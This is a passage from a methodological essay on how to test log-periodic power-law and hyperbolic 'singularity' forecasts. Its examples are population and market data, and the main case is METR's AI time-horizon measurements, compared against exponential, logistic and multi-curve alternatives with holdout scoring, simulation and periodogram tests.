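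Johansen and Sornette wisely warned readers to treat the extrapolation near the singularity with a "hand-full of salt", since their parameters imply an index of roughly 80 billion at the critical time. But they were also reassured by several popular books from 1999 that forecast a Dow of 36,000, 40,000 or 100,000. The same long boom influenced both the books' authors and the data at the end of the fit.

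### What could refute such a forecast?

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They argued that friction and the finite size of a system always smooth out a real singularity before anything becomes infinite. Their example was a coin spinning to rest on a table. In theory its motion speeds up without limit, but air resistance and contact with the table stop it first. They therefore saw the slowdown as a sign that the transition to a new regime had already begun.

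They add that the slowdown started only about 80 years before the critical time, or 4% of the 2,000 years they studied. That percentage depends on starting in year 0. Most of the growth came after 1804, when the population reached one billion, and 80 years is about a third of the time between 1804 and 2052.

Rounding-off is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own table. If the formula stopped applying properly after 1970, the fit to data ending in 1970 should be the cleanest. But the paper left out that fit, and the fit's date of 2034 is well outside the paper's margin.

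If slower growth counts as rounding-off, the forecast is consistent with both faster and slower growth. The only remaining claim is that some new regime will begin around the middle of the century. Johansen and Sornette suggest that this could be a severe recession, a balance with nature or the colonisation of other planets, so it is hard to think of a future that would prove them wrong. Falling birth rates can also explain the slowdown without a critical time.

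Market forecasts come with similar allowances. Yan and colleagues say that about a third of bubbles end smoothly, without a crash, and Sornette and colleagues exclude crashes caused by outside events. Forecasters can therefore count a false alarm as a bubble that ended smoothly and a missed crash as one caused by an outside event.

Both allowances are plausible, but together they mean that no single event can refute the model, although a long series of forecasts could. If two thirds of bubbles end in a crash, the chance of two or fewer crashes after ten independent, correctly identified bubbles is about 0.3%. Such a result would be strong evidence against the model if the forecasters had defined a crash beforehand.

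There is less to test a technology forecast against, because a cumulative count cannot crash. The yearly number of notable AI systems has fallen since 2023. Someone who had forecast a critical time of 2040 could attribute this fall to rounding-off before that date, but the multi-logistic model of Jin and colleagues also forecasts a slowdown, without a singularity. Johansen and Sornette put rounding-off in the last 4% of the period for population, but they took that figure from what had already happened, not from their theory, so it sets no limit for AI. If the same limit did apply to AI, rounding-off would begin no earlier than about four years before 2040, and a lasting slowdown from 2023 would count against the forecast.

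## How can a forecaster test whether the curve is worth using?

A forecaster can test an LPPL by choosing the data and the alternative curves in advance, withholding the most recent years from the fit, and checking whether the LPPL forecasts those years better than the alternatives. Jin and colleagues scored their curves only on the data they had fitted. Recent disputes over another measure of AI, the length of the tasks it can complete, show how misleading comparisons based only on fitted data can be.

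### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate p on tasks of length T:

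ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ T

A more capable model has a higher α, while β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit.

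The scale used to measure progress can create bends in the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steadily improving series of models would advance quickly through the easier range and then seem to slow down, and a forecaster fitting an LPPL could mistake that change for a ripple.

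The scale can create a singularity. If α stays the same and the slope β falls by a third, a 12-hour horizon becomes about 320 hours (with T in minutes), and as β approaches zero, the horizon goes to infinity. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the trend in β makes a finite-time blow-up plausible, but warns that the trend is too noisy to extrapolate by itself.

The general trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks. That bias could change the doubling time, and a forecaster looking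 for a singularity could mistake the change for evidence of one.

### The hyperbola and its correction

Shortly after the release of GPT-5, an online analysis claimed that a hyperbola fitted METR's horizons much better than an exponential:

H(t) = k/(tc − t)^q

This hyperbola is the power-law part of the LPPL with A = 0 and m = −q. The fitted singularity fell in November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3. The error kept falling as q increased, until q = 40. This was already a reason for doubt, because a hyperbola with a large q and a distant singularity is almost an exponential.

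A reply then pointed out a mistake in the comparison. The analysis had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. Fitting the exponential to the horizons as well reduced its error from 1.29 to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's 0.21 for q = 2. The exponential also did clearly better when both fits used logarithms. The original analyst accepted the correction.

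That settled which curve fitted better, but not which would forecast better. METR's later estimates for two Claude models can serve as withheld data. The table extends the reply's exponential and three hyperbolas that use the original analysis's dates. It assumes each hyperbola passes through METR's first measurement of GPT-5's horizon, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives as 2 hours 17 minutes.

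| Curve, from data to August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, late November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, early February 2026 | Date of singularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 3.9 hours | 5.6 hours | None |
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | Already infinite | Already infinite | 6 November 2025 |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 6.4 hours | 21 hours | 6 May 2026 |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 5.1 hours | 10 hours | 15 November 2026 |
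| METR's estimate | About 5 hours | About 12 hours | |

The hyperbola with q = 3 misses by a factor of 1.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the exponential. But METR has since changed its set of tasks and corrected a calculation, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon is now about 3 hours. If the forecasts rise in the same proportion as that estimate, the average misses become 1.2 and 1.3. Two data points, one of them with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, are not enough to show which curve forecasts better.

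The hyperbola did well over six months but failed over fifteen, a harder test because that period included the singularity date. On 20 November 2026, five days after the q = 3 curve became infinite, METR published results from a new set with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities, though models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement.

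### The sigmoid that had already passed its midpoint

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic curve described earlier to METR's data and reached the opposite conclusion. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, so the horizons of models released around that date give a rough estimate of it. They were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 in July. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes at the midpoint and a ceiling of about 3.4 hours, or 4.5 hours on METR's current scale.

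Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the lower figure. METR had published the model's horizon of about five hours in December, almost seven weeks before the paper, but the paper's data ended with a model from November. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with a horizon of 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the lower end of the interval for that estimate as 5.3 hours, which is above the ceiling on either scale. The sigmoid's low squared error on the earlier data did not show that its ceiling was right.

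Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for a base model's ability and one for its reasoning ability. Its curve stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off, so the Claude results do not refute it. METR's November results are evidence against a plateau on tasks that a computer can check, although the new tasks make an exact comparison difficult.

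### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a better example of how to test growth curves. It compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from the programming benchmark WeirdML.

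Epoch AI tested every curve with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted the curves to an early part of each series, recorded their errors on later points, then added one observation to the fitted part and repeated the process. For METR's horizons, the first window ended in January 2024. Epoch AI scored forecasts at several distances into the future but chose six months as the main one beforehand, so it could not pick the distance that gave the most interesting result.

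Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolated between record-breaking models so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. Finally, it checked whether dropping a single observation, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first. It counted a curve among the best performers if the curve ranked first in at least 5% of these trials.

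Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and one for other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best.

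A forecaster in January 2024 could not have drawn the winning pair of lines, because one of them is for reasoning models and OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, that September. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the trend broke, but weaker evidence that a forecaster could have predicted the break. An LPPL has a similar problem if the forecaster chooses it because the past data already seem to contain waves.

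Epoch AI did not include an LPPL and could hardly have fitted one to its data. The smallest windows had only about four or five points for fitting each curve, fewer than the LPPL's seven parameters.

### A forecast that can fail

Runchey argues that the LPPL is valuable because it commits a forecaster to a date. If a fit to METR's data puts tc between 2028 and 2030 and the trend has not changed by the end of 2030, the forecast was wrong. An exponential with a seven-month doubling time has no such date, and METR has not said what would make it abandon the exponential instead of adjusting the doubling time.

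The curve could also fail earlier. In Runchey's version, which uses the logarithm of the horizon, an exponent of 1 or more means growth is not heading for a singularity. It would also count against the curve if the data showed no ripples that shorten towards tc. Runchey promised to drop the hypothesis for METR's data if a competent fit within twelve months failed either test.

The way the forecaster runs the fit determines whether these conditions can fail. The usual search allows only exponents between 0.1 and 0.9, so it cannot return one above 1. A fair test must search a wider range and treat a value at the edge as a failure.

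The date also commits the forecaster to less than it seems to, because the fitting method considers only critical times after the last data point. If 2030 passes without the predicted change, a new fit will return a later date, just as the date for world population moved later when Johansen and Sornette added data. The original forecast counts as a failure only if the forecaster published it, keeps it on record and treats the new date as a new forecast.

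A forecaster must also define what should happen at tc. Runchey suggests that the time horizon would stop being a finite, meaningful number. But with an exponent between 0 and 1, the formula gives a finite horizon at tc, and only its rate of growth becomes infinite. Runchey's definition could also count a measurement problem as a successful forecast. On 8 May 2026, two days after the singularity predicted by the hyperbola with q = 2, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A defender of the curve could claim that this was the predicted breakdown, even though the measurements were unreliable because METR had run short of hard tasks.

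Exponential forecasts can also fail, often sooner. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 had convinced her that this was much too conservative. A forecast that gives a range for every year can be tested each year, instead of only once, as with a critical time of 2040.

Runchey did not fit the LPPL, because METR's series is too short to estimate seven parameters with useful confidence intervals. No one fitted it in the hyperbola dispute, the paper by Ge and colleagues or Epoch AI's comparison either. Runchey's proposal is therefore still only a plan for testing the LPPL on METR's data.

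### Setting the rules for yearly counts

To test the LPPL on yearly counts, a forecaster should first save a dated copy of the data and write down what qualifies as an item. Similarly, METR (2026) learned from changing its tasks how important it is to define what they are meant to represent. For AI systems, the copy should include years with no new systems, and the forecaster should decide how to treat late additions. One option is to score every forecast against the count as it stands two years after the year being forecast.

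The next step is to name the models to compare with the curve. Reasonable choices are an exponential, a logistic, a sum of two or three logistic waves, and a forecast that repeats the latest yearly count. All of them should use the same data on the same scale, with the same error score and an equally thorough search, a rule that would have prevented the hyperbola dispute.

The forecaster should then fit the yearly additions as well as the running total. With x = tc − t, the slope of the LPPL gives their approximate size:

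yearly additions = x^(m−1)[b + c₁ cos(ω ln x) + c₂ sin(ω ln x)]

The constant A disappears, leaving six parameters, and the three-parameter search works as before. Large counts vary more than small ones, so it makes sense to divide each residual by the square root of the expected count. If the fit to the additions gives a very different tc from the fit to the total, the ripples in the total may be an artifact of adding up noise.

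Forecasts should also be scored on the additions, as a small example shows. The AI Index lists 91 notable models for 2022 and 119 for 2023. Suppose that a forecaster withholds 2024 and 2025 and compares two simple rules, one that repeats the count for 2023 and one that repeats its 31% growth:

| Forecast | New models, 2024 | New models, 2025 | Total from 2022 to 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same number each year | 119 (21% too high) | 119 (25% too high) | 448 (11% too high) |
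| Same growth each year | 156 (59% too high) | 203 (114% too high) | 569 (41% too high) |
| Actual | 98 | 95 | 403 |

Repeating the number is better by either measure, but the totals make both rules look much more accurate than they were. If the total started in 1950, the errors would look smaller still. An LPPL is useful only if it beats repeating the number, which takes no fitting.

One pair of withheld years is too few to judge the curves by. With data to 2025, the forecaster can fit each curve to the years up to 2010 and forecast 2011 to 2013, then refit through 2011 and forecast 2012 to 2014, and so on. This gives 13 three-year forecasts, but because they overlap, they contain only about as much information as five separate ones. A narrow win for one curve would therefore be weak evidence that it forecasts better. The forecaster also has to choose the ranges for m and ω, and the number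 of waves in the rival model, without looking at the withheld years.

### Simulated histories

Simulation can show whether a good LPPL fit is surprising. The forecaster fits the wave model to the real additions and uses the curve as the expected number of new systems each year. A computer then draws a random count around each expected number and adds up the counts to make an artificial history. It repeats this to make 1,000 histories that contain waves and chance variation but no critical time.

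The forecaster fits both the LPPL and the wave model to each simulated history and records the difference in AIC. If the LPPL does as well against the wave model in 300 of the 1,000 histories as it does on the real data, its score on the real data is no evidence for a singularity. If it does so in only five, the wave model would rarely produce such a score. Real counts probably vary more than independent random draws because laboratories often release systems in clusters, so the simulation should use the variation seen in the real additions.

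It also helps to run the test on histories simulated from an LPPL. If the test rarely detects the LPPL even in these, the series is too short to settle the question, and a poor result on the real data is only weak evidence against the curve.

### Ripples in the residuals

A forecaster can test for the ripples directly with a Lomb periodogram, which measures how strongly waves of different frequencies appear in unevenly spaced data. The method suits yearly counts because the LPPL's ripples are regular only in u = ln(tc − t), where recent years are further apart than early ones.

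The forecaster first fits the power law without a ripple to the yearly additions and takes the residuals. For each trial value of ω, a regression then finds the best mixture of cos(ωu) and sin(ωu), and the strength of the wave is

P(ω) = (SSR without the wave − SSR with the wave)/(2s²)

where s² is the variance of the residuals. A tall peak at the ω of the LPPL fit supports the ripple, particularly if it stays in place when the forecaster tries other plausible critical times.

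The height at which a peak is unlikely to be due to chance depends on the noise and on how many frequencies the forecaster tries. In independent random noise, P has a probability of e^(−5), or about 0.7%, of exceeding 5 at a given frequency. A search of 20 independent frequencies finds at least one such peak about 13% of the time. These figures do not apply to running totals. For those, the forecaster should compare the highest peak with the highest peaks in the simulated histories.

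### Keeping a record of tc

The last part of the test takes years. Each year, when new data arrive, the forecaster refits the curve by the same rules and records the best-fitting tc, its likelihood interval and the last year of data. The forecaster can practice on past data by fitting the curve to data through 2010, then through 2011, and so on.

A plot of the critical time, tc, against the last year of data used in each fit shows whether tc is stable. If the critical time is real, the points should scatter around a horizontal line, and the interval around tc should narrow as the date approaches. If tc moves later by about one year for every year of new data, it has no forecasting value.

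The forecaster should set the limit in advance, for example by committing to withdraw the forecast if tc moves by more than five years over the next ten updates. A stable tc would not prove that the LPPL is right, since consecutive fits share most of their data. The forecaster can use the simulated wave histories to estimate how often tc stays that stable by chance.
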